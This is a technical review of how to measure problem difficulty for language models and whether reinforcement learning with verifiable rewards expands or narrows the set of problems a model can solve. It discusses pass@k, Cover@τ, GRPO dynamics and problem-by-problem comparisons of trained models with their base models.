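In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (*Nature*, 2026), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues object that IRT difficulties depend on which models are in the sample, and so go out of date as models improve. They instead rate what a problem requires before any model attempts it.

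The method uses 18 rubrics. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a problem is and how much material it contains. Each rubric describes levels from 0 to 5+, with three example problems per level. One of the paper's examples is a logic puzzle in which the solver reads four statements about how five groups overlap and works out what follows about the first and last groups. It might be at level 4 for logical reasoning but level 0 for understanding other people's minds.

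The levels are meant to reflect how few people can solve a problem. For a level 3 problem, it should take a sample of about 1,000 people to be 95 percent sure of including at least one who can solve it. For level 4, it should take about 10,000. Zhou and colleagues used this as a rule of thumb for writing the rubrics and leave calibrating it on real people to future work.

The separate rating for amount of material distinguishes how much work a problem involves from how advanced it is. Ten simple additions, marked correct only if all ten are right, are harder than one but require no more advanced arithmetic. A generator setting that counts steps would not separate these two kinds of difficulty.

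GPT-4o rated 16,108 problems from 20 existing test collections on all 18 scales. To check the ratings, five of the paper's authors rated samples by hand and settled their larger disagreements through discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good.

The researchers then ran 15 language models on the problems and fitted a curve of success rate against level on each scale, using only problems where no other demand had a higher level. A model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half of the time. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct had an ability of 4.3 on the scale for knowledge of the natural sciences, and its average accuracy on the problems used for that estimate was 62 percent. If the test contained many more copies of the hardest problems, its accuracy would drop below 40 percent, but its estimated ability would stay at 4.3.

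To test whether the ratings predict results, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical model for each language model. Each statistical model used a problem's 18 ratings and a measure of how easy the answer is to guess to estimate the language model's chance of success. The table gives the probability that a problem the language model solved received a higher estimate than one it failed, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

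| Problems being predicted | Score |
|---|---|
| New problems from familiar tasks | 0.84 |
| Tasks left out of the training data | 0.81 |
| Whole test collections left out | 0.75 |

A language model fine-tuned to predict success from the full text of each problem scored about as well on familiar tasks but only 0.79 on new ones. The ratings therefore contain information about difficulty that also applies to unfamiliar tests, though a score of 0.75 leaves many individual results unexplained.

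The scales are weakest at the highest difficulty levels. Few of the problems reach level 5, and the best models in the study, such as OpenAI's o1 from 2024, still solved a good share of those, so estimates of their ability above level 5 are extrapolations. The fitted curves also include an artificial point at level 20, where success is assumed to be zero, and this point carries half of the weight. A strong model's measured ability therefore depends partly on that assumption. Measuring newer models will require harder problems and raters who can judge them, and the human raters already had trouble with problems outside their expertise.

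### Human time and frozen models

An evaluator can also time skilled people on each problem and use the average as its difficulty, as METR does for its time horizons. The result is easy to understand, and *BRIDGE* (2026) uses human times to interpret the arbitrary units of IRT. But time depends on the amount of work as well as its difficulty, so copying out a thousand figures can take longer than a short proof that few people could find. The times also depend on who takes part, since a specialist may need minutes for a problem that takes a newcomer days.

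The remaining method is to have one frozen model attempt every problem several times and use its failure rate on each as the difficulty. Researchers used this check on OpenSIR, a method in which a model sets its own problems. The scale stays fixed because the reference model doesn't change. However, it can't distinguish a problem just beyond the reference model from an impossible one, since both have a failure rate of 100 percent. It also reflects the peculiarities of a single model, which is why Kordi and colleagues preferred to use thousands of models.

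| Scale | Follows what models find hard | Can rank problems that no model solves | Changes as new models appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator settings | Only if tests confirm it | Yes | No |
| Item response theory | Yes, for the models in the sample | No | Yes, unless shared problems link the tests |
| Rated demands | Fairly well | Yes, up to about level 5 | No, if rubrics and rater stay the same |
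| Human time | Only if tests confirm it | Yes, if people can solve them | No |
| Frozen model | Yes, for that one model | No | No |

Difficulty scales based on model results stop being useful where models always fail, and other scales need model results to confirm that they order problems correctly. An evaluator can combine the two approaches by checking that a problem generator's settings match difficulty in the range where models sometimes succeed, then extending those settings to produce harder problems. This assumes that the pattern continues beyond the tested range, but 3-SAT shows that it may not.

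### Making a test harder

Once models solve most of a test, its owners have to make it harder while keeping new results comparable with earlier ones. *FrontierCS* (Mang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) sets out three rules for doing this. Its test has 156 computer science problems for which nobody knows the best solution, such as packing irregular blocks into the smallest possible rectangle. Models submit programs, which score 0 if they do no better than a trivial method and 100 if they match a human expert's solution.

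The rules allow the owners to:

1. add new tasks;
2. make existing tasks harder without rewriting the question, for example with larger inputs or tighter limits on time and memory;
3. improve the expert solution, or raise the threshold for a full score.

Mang and colleagues write that these rules preserve comparability across versions. The questions do stay recognisable, but a program's score can fall when the expert solution improves. In one task, a program must discover a hidden ordering of 1,000 numbers with as few queries as possible. The trivial method needs about 10,000 queries and the expert's about 6,000, so a program that needs 7,000 scores 75. If the expert solution improves to 5,000 queries, the same program scores 60. The owners can avoid this false decline by publishing query counts or rescoring old submissions.

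When a benchmark's maintainers change the inputs or limits, they can rerun the old programs under the new conditions, although the older model might have written a different program if it had known about them. New tasks require more work, because older models have to attempt them too. If those models are no longer available, the unchanged tasks can link the versions, as in IRT. The scoring still sometimes has to change, because scores stop at 100 and the old version can't measure further improvement on a task once models match the expert.

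### Ceilings on a faulty scale

Problems that are harder for people are often no harder for models. Kordi and colleagues compared their IRT difficulties with human measures such as school grade, expert ratings and number of reasoning steps, and most of the correlations were weak. The number of steps correlated with difficulty for models at 0.49 on GSM8K, but at −0.08 on MATH, a collection of competition problems. Each level of human difficulty contained roughly equal numbers of problems from every band of difficulty for models.

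On such a scale, a small gain in reliability can look like a great advance. In this invented example, people find each level harder than the last, but the model finds levels 2 to 4 about equally hard:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Ceiling at 70 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90 | 67 | 68 | 66 | 20 | Level 1 |
| After training | 92 | 72 | 73 | 71 | 22 | Level 4 |

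Gains of about 5 points raise the ceiling by three levels. The stricter rule that stops at the first failed level gives the same result. The problem is visible in the raw success rates, which barely differ between levels 2 and 4.

Levels in the wrong order cause a different error. *ArgGYM* (2026) reports a model's accuracy on problems in non-monotonic logic, where new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. Problems are supposed to get harder with depth, but the model scored 28, 74, 58, 78 and 50 percent at depths 1 to 5. With a 70 percent threshold, its ceiling is depth 4 if we take the highest level it passed. But if we stop at the first failure, it has no ceiling, because it failed depth 1, and improvement at greater depths alone couldn't change that. Depths 3 to 5 had only 20 to 40 problems each, but depth 1 had 160 and depth 2 had 236, so chance can't explain the jump from 28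 to 74 percent.

An evaluator who finds such a pattern can reorder the levels by the results of other models. The evaluator has to set the new order before training, without using results from the model under study. If the evaluator re-ranked the problems after every phase by how often that model failed them, newly solved problems would move down the scale and the ones it still failed would always be at the top. The model could then learn to solve much harder problems while its measured ceiling hardly moved.

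## What the mathematics of sampling and training implies

When a model fails a problem in every attempt, the problem may be impossible for it, or the attempts may have been too few. A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of token v = e^(score of v) / (sum of e^(score) over all tokens)

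Language models compute token probabilities with exponentials, which are never zero, so every token has some chance of coming next and almost every answer has some chance of appearing. In this literal sense, nearly every problem with a written answer is within reach of every language model, but the chance of success can be extremely small. If a solution takes 100 steps and the model gets each one right 90 percent of the time, it succeeds about once in 38,000 tries. At 50 percent per step, it succeeds about once in 10^30 tries.

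Sampling settings can also reduce small probabilities to zero. Zhou, like many evaluators, lets the model choose at each step only among the most probable tokens that together make up 95 percent of the probability.

### Reach at a stated budget

An evaluator can therefore measure only *effective reach*, the set of problems that a model has a stated chance of solving within a stated budget. A model needs a success probability of about 0.27 percent per attempt to have an even chance of solving a problem within 256 attempts, and 4.2 percent to have the same chance within 16.

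*Observed reach* is the set of problems that the model solved at least once in the attempts it actually made. For a problem with no successes in n attempts, the evaluator can still calculate an upper bound on the success probability p. Setting the chance of n failures in a row, (1 − p)^n, to 5 percent gives the 95 percent upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 128 failures the bound is 2.3 percent, and after 1,024 it is 0.29 percent. A problem with a true success probability of 0.1 percent would still be unsolved after 128 attempts 88 percent of the time, but would be solved at least once in 4,096 attempts 98 percent of the time.

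The bound holds for one problem at a time. If a model has a 2.3 percent chance of success per attempt on each of 1,000 problems, about 50 of them will show no success in 128 attempts. An evaluator who tests a later model on those 50 will see "new" successes even if the model has not changed. The evaluator can detect this by giving the old model fresh attempts at the same problems.

### What ideal training would do

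Zhou describes a model's answers to a problem as a mixture of two modes. The correct mode has probability w, and the incorrect mode has probability 1 − w. Suppose training could take every possible answer into account and find the exact optimum of the RLVR objective, reward minus a KL penalty. It would multiply the probability of each correct answer by e^β and then rescale, so that the correct mode ends up with

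w·e^β / (w·e^β + 1 − w)

In this formula, β is the reward for a correct answer divided by the weight of the penalty, so a larger β favors correct answers more strongly. In the objective given earlier, β was the weight of the penalty itself. With w = 0.01 and β = 5, e^β is about 148 and the formula gives 1.48 / (1.48 + 0.99), or 0.60, so a solution that appeared once in 100 attempts now appears in three out of five.

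This ideal training never lowers the chance of a correct answer. It also adds no new solutions, since a w of zero stays at zero and the probability of every correct answer grows by the same factor. It can still move the frontier with the budget unchanged. If w is 0.01 percent, the same push raises it to about 1.5 percent, and the chance of solving the problem within 128 attempts goes from 1.3 to 85 percent, although the model could in principle have written every one of those solutions before training. People who say that RLVR only amplifies existing solutions may therefore be describing the same change as people who say that it extends what a model can solve.

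### Groups without a success

In practice, training uses only the answers that the model samples. In a common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes a group of answers to each problem, often eight. The algorithm then gives each answer an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in eight is correct, it gets an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

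If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability w, a group of eight attempts contains no success with probability (1 − w)^8. For w = 0.01 that is 92 percent, so training has to sample about 13 groups on average to get one with a correct answer. For w = 0.002 it is 98.4 percent. Groups in which every answer is correct are as uninformative as groups in which every answer is wrong. *DRIFT* (2026), which sorts training problems by difficulty, calculates that at least 80 percent of groups contain both right and wrong answers only when the success rate is roughly between 20 and 80 percent.

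In *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) pool the answers to a question with the answers to three rephrased versions of it. For one small model, this made groups with identical rewards 18.6 percent less common. Pooling helps mostly when a rephrasing makes the question easier for the model. If w, the chance that an answer is correct, stayed at 0.01 for all four versions, all 32 pooled answers would still be wrong 72 percent of the time.

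*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tests how the starting probability affects learning. The researchers trained copies of a model to be more or less likely to write a particular string, then rewarded these copies and the original for writing it. The copy of Qwen3-8B that began with a 42.8 percent chance of writing the string learned the behaviour. The original model and the copy trained to be less likely to write it both began at 0.00 percent and did not learn it. These results match the calculation for a single isolated target. Experiments with graded tasks test whether practice on easier problems can lead to a first success on harder ones.

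### Zhou's study of pass@k inversion

According to Zhou, training on easier problems can make the rare correct answer to a harder problem even less likely. All problems share the same parameters, so updates on the easier ones make the model concentrate its probability on fewer answers everywhere. This can happen before any group of samples includes the rare correct answer. A group of eight failures does not in itself push the model away from that answer.

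Zhou idealises the end of this process as commitment. Where w is above some cut-off, the trained model always answers correctly, and where w is below it, the model never does. Take two problems, with w at 30 percent and 1 percent, and a cut-off of 10 percent:

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 96% |
| After training | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

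Single-attempt accuracy triples while the score with many attempts falls by almost half. Zhou calls this *pass@k inversion*. The model assumes the commitment instead of deriving it from GRPO, so the argument depends on whether real training behaves this way.

To find out, Zhou sorts problems into four regimes by how often the untrained base model solves them:

| Regime | Base model's success rate per attempt | What the theory predicts |
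|---|---|---|
| Solved-easy | Above 60% | Training safely improves reliability |
| Reachable | 10 to 60% | Groups usually contain successes, so training helps |
| Boundary | About 0.2 to 10% | Training may destroy rare solutions |
| Out of reach | Below about 0.2% | There is little to lose |

The lower limit of the boundary regime corresponds to a 40 percent chance of success in 256 attempts.

Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B three times with GRPO on olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH. Pass@1 on the test problems rose from 10.2 to 25.1 percent on average. Pass@256 fell slightly, from 69.1 to 68.3 percent, and was below the base model's in all three runs. At 64 attempts, the trained model was still ahead by 3 points.

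The average is small, but the losses on boundary problems were large. In a separate set of 3,000 problems, pass@256 on boundary problems fell by 39 points, and the trained model failed on average to solve 654 of the boundary problems that the base model had solved. Zhou assigned the regimes using a separate batch of base-model attempts, so the selection effect described above can't explain the loss. Training produced almost no correct answers to out-of-reach problems. One appendix table is hard to reconcile with these numbers, because it lists only 201 lost problems across all regimes, fewer than the 654 in the boundary regime alone.

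Zhou then changed the training to test the explanation. Before training on a problem, the modified method samples eight answers from the frozen base model. If none is correct, it protects the problem by replacing the reward with a penalty for moving away from the base model. The number of lost boundary problems fell from 654 to 91, pass@1 rose to 29.0 percent, and pass@256 rose to 73.0 percent. Protecting a random 70 percent of the problems worked much less well, with boundary pass@256 still down 24 points in a single run. The choice of which problems to protect therefore matters, as the theory predicts.

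*F-GRPO* (2026), which modifies GRPO with the same aim, took the five least likely correct solutions to each of 97 problems and measured their probability after training. On 89 of the problems, it was higher under the modified algorithm than under ordinary GRPO, so how much probability rare correct solutions keep depends on the algorithm.

Zhou's evidence covers one model family and two mathematics tests. On the easier test, MATH500, the base model already solved 96.2 percent of problems within 256 attempts, and training raised this to 97.2 percent.

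### Early narrowing and later widening

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, argue that this narrowing is only the first of two stages, and that longer training can reverse it. They analyse the scores from which softmax calculates probabilities. When advantages are measured against the average reward, their formula for the expected change in the score of an option simplifies to

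η · π · (r − r̄)

where η is the learning rate, π is the option's current probability, r is its reward and r̄ is the average reward over all options. Suppose a familiar option has a reward of 0.5 and a probability of 50 percent. A better but rare one has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1 percent, and a wrong one has a reward of 0 and takes the remaining 49 percent. The average reward is 0.26. The familiar option's score rises by 0.12η and the rare option's by only 0.0074η, because the model hardly ever samples it.

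Later, the wrong option has disappeared, and the familiar option has a probability of 99 percent and the rare one 1 percent. The average reward is now 0.505, slightly above the familiar option's reward, so the familiar option's score starts to fall while the rare one's rises. A researcher who stopped early would have seen only the first stage.

The reversal requires the rare option to receive a higher reward than the familiar one. An ordinary verifier gives every correct answer the same reward, so once the wrong option is gone, both remaining options receive exactly the average and further training changes nothing. Yao and colleagues justify unequal rewards by citing the correction factors that training applies to answers sampled from a slightly older version of the model, but they treat those factors as roughly 1 when deriving the formula.

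A better defence is to treat the options as opening steps instead of complete answers. If one approach leads to a correct answer half the time and another 90 percent of the time, their average rewards differ even though the verifier only marks answers right or wrong. Longer training can then favour the better approach, as long as the model still tries it sometimes.

The two accounts also differ on whether the rare option keeps its probability until the second stage. In Yao and colleagues' toy model it roughly does, while in Zhou's account, updates on other problems reduce it before then. If the probability falls from 1 percent to 0.001 percent, only about one in 12,500 groups of eight samples will contain the option. Long runs also lose their learning signal, because a group with identical rewards provides none. In a simulation of 6,000 problems, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations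 on One Number* (2026) finds that the share of such groups climbs towards 100 percent as the model masters more problems.

The experiments don't settle the matter. Yao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and with a variant that learns only from the below-average answers in each group. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, pass@256 was 46.7 percent for both the base model and ordinary GRPO, and 66.7 percent for the variant, a gain of six problems. But on the 500 problems of MATH-500, pass@256 fell from 88.0 to about 72 percent under both methods. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, pass@256 fell on all three competition tests. Yao and colleagues compare trained models with their base models, and do not show pass@k falling and then recovering within one run.

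Zhou compared the model after 300 and 1,000 updates in the same run. Pass@1 was 25.0 percent at both points, but the loss on boundary problems grew from 16 to 39 points. Longer training therefore further reduced the range of problems the model could solve without making it more accurate. The second stage in the two-stage account could still begin after more than 1,000 updates, but the account gives no way to predict when.

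### Formal results on coverage

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that both stages can occur and that the second can take impractically long. In the paper's construction, the base model needs at most six attempts, on average, to produce a best possible answer, a quantity the paper calls *response coverage*. The model is then trained with REINFORCE, the basic algorithm behind GRPO, using exact updates without sampling error. During the first stage, the average reward rises while the probability of the best answer becomes exponentially small. The probability eventually recovers, but the number of steps needed grows exponentially as the target gets closer to perfect performance.

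The formula for score changes shows how training can make the best answer less likely even as the average reward rises. Suppose a model has three possible answers. The best has a reward of 1 and a probability of 10 percent, the second best has a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 80 percent, and the third has a reward of 0 and a probability of 10 percent. The average reward is 0.82. With a learning rate of 1, the best answer's score rises by 0.018, but the second best's rises by 0.064 because the model produces it much more often. Softmax probabilities depend on the differences between scores, so the best answer's probability falls to 9.7 percent, while the average reward rises to 0.83.

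On a single problem, the average reward can rise while the success probability falls only if rewards are graded. When answers are only right or wrong, the average reward is the success probability. For RLVR with an ordinary verifier, the drop in success probability therefore has to come from sampling or from interference between problems, as Zhou proposes.

A stronger KL penalty towards the base model would prevent the collapse but also hold back improvement. Huang and colleagues instead recommend penalizing distance from the most recent version of the model. In the ideal case, five rounds with β = 1 have the same effect as one with β = 5. Over those five rounds, a correct mode that starts at 1 percent rises to 2.7, 6.9, 17, 36 and then 60 percent. They prove that if each round comes close enough to its ideal result, every version produces a best answer at least half as often as the base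 model on most problems.

*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and a verifier picks the best, succeeds if and only if the model gives good answers enough probability for N attempts to find them. In the paper's experiments on a graph-search task, this coverage sometimes got worse while the model's average prediction error kept falling. The base-model checkpoint that predicts text best is therefore not always the best starting point for RLVR.

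*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) proves that the number of answers a verifier has to check grows in proportion to 1/w when the base model has a realistic chance of answering correctly. When the base model does no better than random choice, the number can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. With 10 choices at each of 20 steps, for example, there are 10^20 possible answers. If the verifier checks every step instead of only the final answer, the learner can find each correct choice separately, which takes at most 200 checks. The number of checks needed therefore depends on the kind of feedback as well as on the base model.

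These are worst cases for simplified models in which only the final layer is trained, and each problem has one correct answer. Real problems often share steps, and training on one can raise w on another. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also estimated success probabilities on MATH500 for Qwen3-8B and its base model, and both estimates were zero for some problems. The zero-success bound applies to those estimates too.

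### Guessing and Cover@τ

Guessing can inflate pass@k even when a test has many possible answers. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guesses at random has a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.999^1024) of solving a problem within 1,024 attempts, and a 23 percent chance within 256. Dragoi and colleagues found that the base model solved all the probability problems with only 30 different answers within 8,192 attempts.

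A model can overtake a better one at large k just because its guesses are more varied. This could explain why base models overtake their RLVR-trained versions at large k, as Yue and colleagues report. The explanation is much weaker for programming, where random text almost never passes a set of tests.

Dragoi and colleagues propose *Cover@τ*, the share of problems that a model solves with a probability of at least τ per attempt. At a low τ, it measures the share of problems the model solves at least occasionally, and at a high τ, the share it solves reliably. Two models can have the same pass@1 of 0.5 but different Cover@τ. A model that solves every problem half of the time has a Cover@τ of 1 up to τ = 0.5 and zero above that. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the others has a Cover@τ of 0.5 at every τ above zero.

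Pass@k turns out to be a weighted average of this curve. For one problem with success probability p, differentiating 1 − (1 − p)^k gives k(1 − p)^(k−1), so

1 − (1 − p)^k = ∫ from 0 to p of k(1 − τ)^(k−1) dτ

A threshold τ contributes to the integral only if the problem's success probability is at least τ. Averaging over all problems therefore gives

pass@k = ∫ from 0 to 1 of k(1 − τ)^(k−1) · Cover@τ dτ

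With k = 1, every threshold has the same weight, so pass@1 is the area under the curve. With k = 256, 92 percent of the weight falls on thresholds below 1 percent, so pass@256 is almost the same whether a model solves a problem 5 percent or 95 percent of the time.

Dragoi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several algorithms on five types of problem from OMEGA and tested it on variants of the training problems. The table shows averages in percent. The KL-Cov algorithm is designed to keep the model's answers varied.

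| | Pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.3 | 14.9 | 1.1 |
| GRPO | 17.9 | 22.7 | 12.0 |
| KL-Cov | 28.3 | 33.6 | 23.3 |

On one of the five types, the base model was well ahead of the trained models at large k and at thresholds below 1 percent, but its coverage had dropped sharply by the time the threshold τ reached 2.5 percent. Much of its apparent advantage came from problems it solved very rarely.

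A higher threshold does not necessarily make Cover@τ a better measure of which problems a model can solve. Any training that improves reliability raises Cover@0.8, so a gain may come entirely from problems the model could already solve. An evaluator looking for newly solvable problems needs a threshold low enough to count rare solutions but clearly above the guessing rate. For AIME, where random guessing succeeds 0.1 percent of the time, 1 percent would be reasonable. Even 256 attempts per problem are barely enough to measure that, since a model with a true success rate of 1 percent would produce two or three correct answers on average and none 8 percent of the time. Like pass@k, Cover@τ also counts correct final answers reached through faulty reasoning.

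## Comparisons of trained models with their base models

RLVR could in theory widen or narrow the range of problems a model solves. To test which it does, researchers give a trained model and its base model the same large number of attempts at the same problems and record which problems each solves at least once.

In April 2025, Yue and colleagues published the comparison that started the dispute, and they presented it later that year at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They tested base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The trained versions came from public projects that had used GRPO to train them on school and competition mathematics. Each model made 128 attempts per problem on the larger tests and 1,024 on small ones such as AIME 2024.

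With one attempt per problem, the trained models solved more problems than their base models. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a test of university-level science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more than its trained version within 128 attempts. Models trained with two other recipes, Oat-Zero and DAPO, led their base models by nearly 30 points on AIME 2024 with one attempt, but fell behind as the number of attempts increased.

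The same crossing appeared in programming, where a wrong program rarely passes the tests by luck, and in mathematics problems with pictures. To rule out lucky answers in ordinary mathematics, Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning by hand. Of the 25 GSM8K questions that the base model solved in fewer than 5 percent of its attempts, 24 had at least one correct answer that came from valid reasoning.

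Lists of solved problems show more than scores do, because they identify any problems that only the trained model solved. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, one base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a published excerpt from a programming test, the base model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model did not solve.

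Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained model's reasoning was already present in the base model. Part of their evidence is that the trained model's answers had low perplexity under the base model. This means that the base model gave the answers' tokens high probability on average, so it could easily have written them. But this test used only two AIME problems, with 16 answers per model, so it provides little evidence about rare solutions to harder problems, where new abilities would show up.

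Their own controlled runs also look more mixed. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with six RLVR algorithms and compared each trained model with the base model at 256 attempts per problem. On MATH500, all six scored slightly higher than the base model, at 96.4 to 97.4 percent against 96.2. On held-out olympiad problems from Omni-MATH, three scored slightly higher and three slightly lower. Longer training led to a clear loss on the olympiad problems, where pass@256 after 450 steps of GRPO was 63.9 percent, about 5 points below the base model.

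Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning, had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested. Small models of this family can therefore learn to solve problems that their base models can't, so size alone can't explain why RLVR failed to teach them to.

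### Longer training and a count of gains and losses

*ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, claimed that prolonged reinforcement learning does expand what a model can solve. They argued that the pattern Yue and colleagues found is specific to fields such as mathematics, where base models already have extensive training, and that RLVR can achieve much more in other fields. They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and added several techniques to GRPO to keep the model exploring. One was a KL penalty whose reference model they periodically replaced with a more recent copy, so that the penalty wouldn't tie the model to its starting point throughout training.

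Four of ProRL's authors then helped to write a more sceptical paper. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, compare the trained and base models problem by problem, with 8,192 attempts at each mathematics problem and 2,048 at each problem in programming, science, language and factual recall. In the paper's 2026 version, the counts for the checkpoint ProRL-1.5B-v2 are:

| | Trained model solves it | Trained model fails |
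|---|---|---|
| **Base model solves it** | 2,388 kept | 175 lost |
| **Base model fails** | 48 gained | 793 unsolved by both |

Three rates summarise the table:

- retention = kept / (kept + lost) = 2,388 / 2,563, or 93.2 percent
- discovery = gained / (kept + gained) = 48 / 2,436, or 2.0 percent
- net change = (gained − lost) / (kept + gained + lost) = −127 / 2,611, or −4.9 percent

"Lost" means only that the model found no correct answer within the budget. Still, chance can't explain the imbalance, because if training had changed nothing, about as many problems would have moved from unsolved to solved as from solved to unsolved.

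The low discovery rate is harder to interpret, because the base model had solved 2,563 problems and left only 841 unsolved, so the trained model had far more problems to lose than to gain. It solved 5.7 percent of the unsolved problems and lost 6.8 percent of the solved ones. In mathematics alone, it gained 9 of the 136 unsolved problems, or 6.6 percent, and lost 62 of the 1,411 solved ones, or 4.4 percent.

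The mix of tests also matters. For an earlier checkpoint, ProRL-1.5B-v1, 26 of the 163 losses came from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. With 2,048 attempts, a model has many chances to guess the right name or date, so losing such a question may be weak evidence about its ability to reason.

Wu and colleagues also plot results on Reasoning Gym, a collection of computer-generated puzzles used in ProRL's training. The table gives the percentage of problems that the base model and ProRL-1.5B-v1 solved, in that order.

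| Puzzle | 1 attempt | 128 attempts | Largest budget shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice probabilities | 0 / 18 | 32 / 100 | 100 / 100 (8,192 attempts) |
| Colouring a 20-point graph | 0 / 88 | 25 / 100 | 90 / 100 (4,096 attempts) |
| Boxnet, a puzzle with structured answers | 2 / 10 | 19 / 29 | 35 / 49 (16,384 attempts) |
| Family relationships | 14 / 84 | 90 / 86 | 100 / 88 (1,024 attempts) |

On the dice puzzles, the type of gain depends on the number of attempts allowed. With 128 attempts, the trained model solved every problem and the base model failed two thirds of them, which counts as frontier movement. With 8,192 attempts, the base model also solved them all, so the same training counts only as a gain within reach. Either way, training lets a user limited to 128 attempts solve new problems. On Boxnet, ProRL still led by about 15 points at 16,384 attempts, which is the paper's best evidence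 for a gain that the base model cannot easily match with more sampling.

Wu and colleagues suggest two explanations for such gains. A base model may get the individual steps right but rarely all of them in one answer, and rewarding complete solutions makes full success more likely. Training may instead teach the model to write answers in a form the verifier accepts. To reduce the second effect, they clarified the instructions and converted alternative notations, such as different ways of writing fractions, before marking the answers.

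Training also made ProRL's final answers less varied. Across five mathematics tests, the entropy of its final answers, a measure of how widely they are spread, fell from 1.30 to 0.66, while its average accuracy rose from 54.5 to 65.4 percent. The model's uncertainty about individual tokens rose slightly. A model can therefore vary its wording more while its answers become more alike, and a researcher who monitors only token-level uncertainty could miss the narrowing.

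### Supervised training on the same problems

In another experiment, Wu and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same 103,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model imitates written solutions, and the other with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Each copy then made 256 attempts at every test problem. The table shows how many problems each copy gained and lost relative to the base model on five of the six tests.

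| Test | SFT gained | SFT lost | DAPO gained | DAPO lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| AMC 2023 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| MATH500 | 15 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Minerva | 28 | 18 | 12 | 34 |
| OlympiadBench | 49 | 25 | 25 | 61 |
| Total | 97 | 46 | 45 | 110 |

On the sixth test, AIME 2024, SFT gained as many problems as it lost, and DAPO gained one overall. DAPO often scored higher than SFT with a single attempt. On Minerva, it scored 40.8 percent against 36.0 percent for SFT, but with 256 attempts SFT led by 66.9 to 55.2 percent.

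This is consistent with the distillation result and shows that the base model could have learned to solve more of these problems. It doesn't isolate the effect of the learning method, though, because one copy was trained on written solutions that included every step, while the other got feedback from a verifier only on whether its final answer was right.

### Overtraining on solved problems

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, reply that standard RLVR would lower pass@256 even if the model were learning to solve new problems. Their argument rests on the derivative of pass@k for a problem that the model solves with probability p, which gives the marginal value of raising p:

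k(1 − p)^(k−1)

Let p be the chance that a model solves a problem in one attempt. The derivative of pass@1 with respect to p is 1 at every p, but the derivative of pass@256 is 256 at p = 0, about 20 at p = 1 percent and 0.0005 at p = 5 percent. If training raises p from zero to 0.1 percent, the chance of solving the problem within 256 attempts rises from 0 to 23 percent. The same increase in p raises that chance from 92 to 94 percent if p starts at 1 percent, and by too little to notice if p starts at 5 percent.

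One correct answer in the usual group of eight suggests that p is about 1/8, and at that rate the model would almost certainly solve the problem within 256 attempts. Further training on the problem can make the model more reliable, but can't raise pass@256. It also keeps shifting probability from rarer solutions to those the model already produces most often. Chen and colleagues call this overtraining. The estimate from eight answers is rough, since a problem with a true success rate of 0.5 percent also yields at least one correct answer in about 4 percent of groups, and training could still raise pass@256 on that problem.

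To test the argument, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 competition problems for 20 epochs, or passes through the training set. On Minerva and OlympiadBench combined, the model averaged about 26 percent on pass@1 and 80 percent on pass@256 before this training. Pass@1 rose to 37.3 percent by epoch 5 and only to 37.7 percent by epoch 20, while pass@256 fell to 75.2 percent and then 70.6 percent. Stopping at epoch 5 would therefore have kept nearly all of the gain in pass@1 but avoided only about half of the fall in pass@256.

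### Training only on failures

In another experiment, the model still attempted every training problem eight times but learned only from problems with a chosen number of successes. Learning only from problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult tests. Learning from problems with more successes tended to lower pass@256, and the drop grew with the number of successes.

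GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, so a model learns nothing from a group of eight failures. Chen and colleagues instead give each wrong answer a reward of −1 and don't subtract the average, so training makes the sampled wrong answers less probable. Because the probabilities of all answers must add up to 1, other answers become more probable, including correct ones that the model has not yet produced. When p is close to zero, even a tiny increase adds a lot to pass@256.

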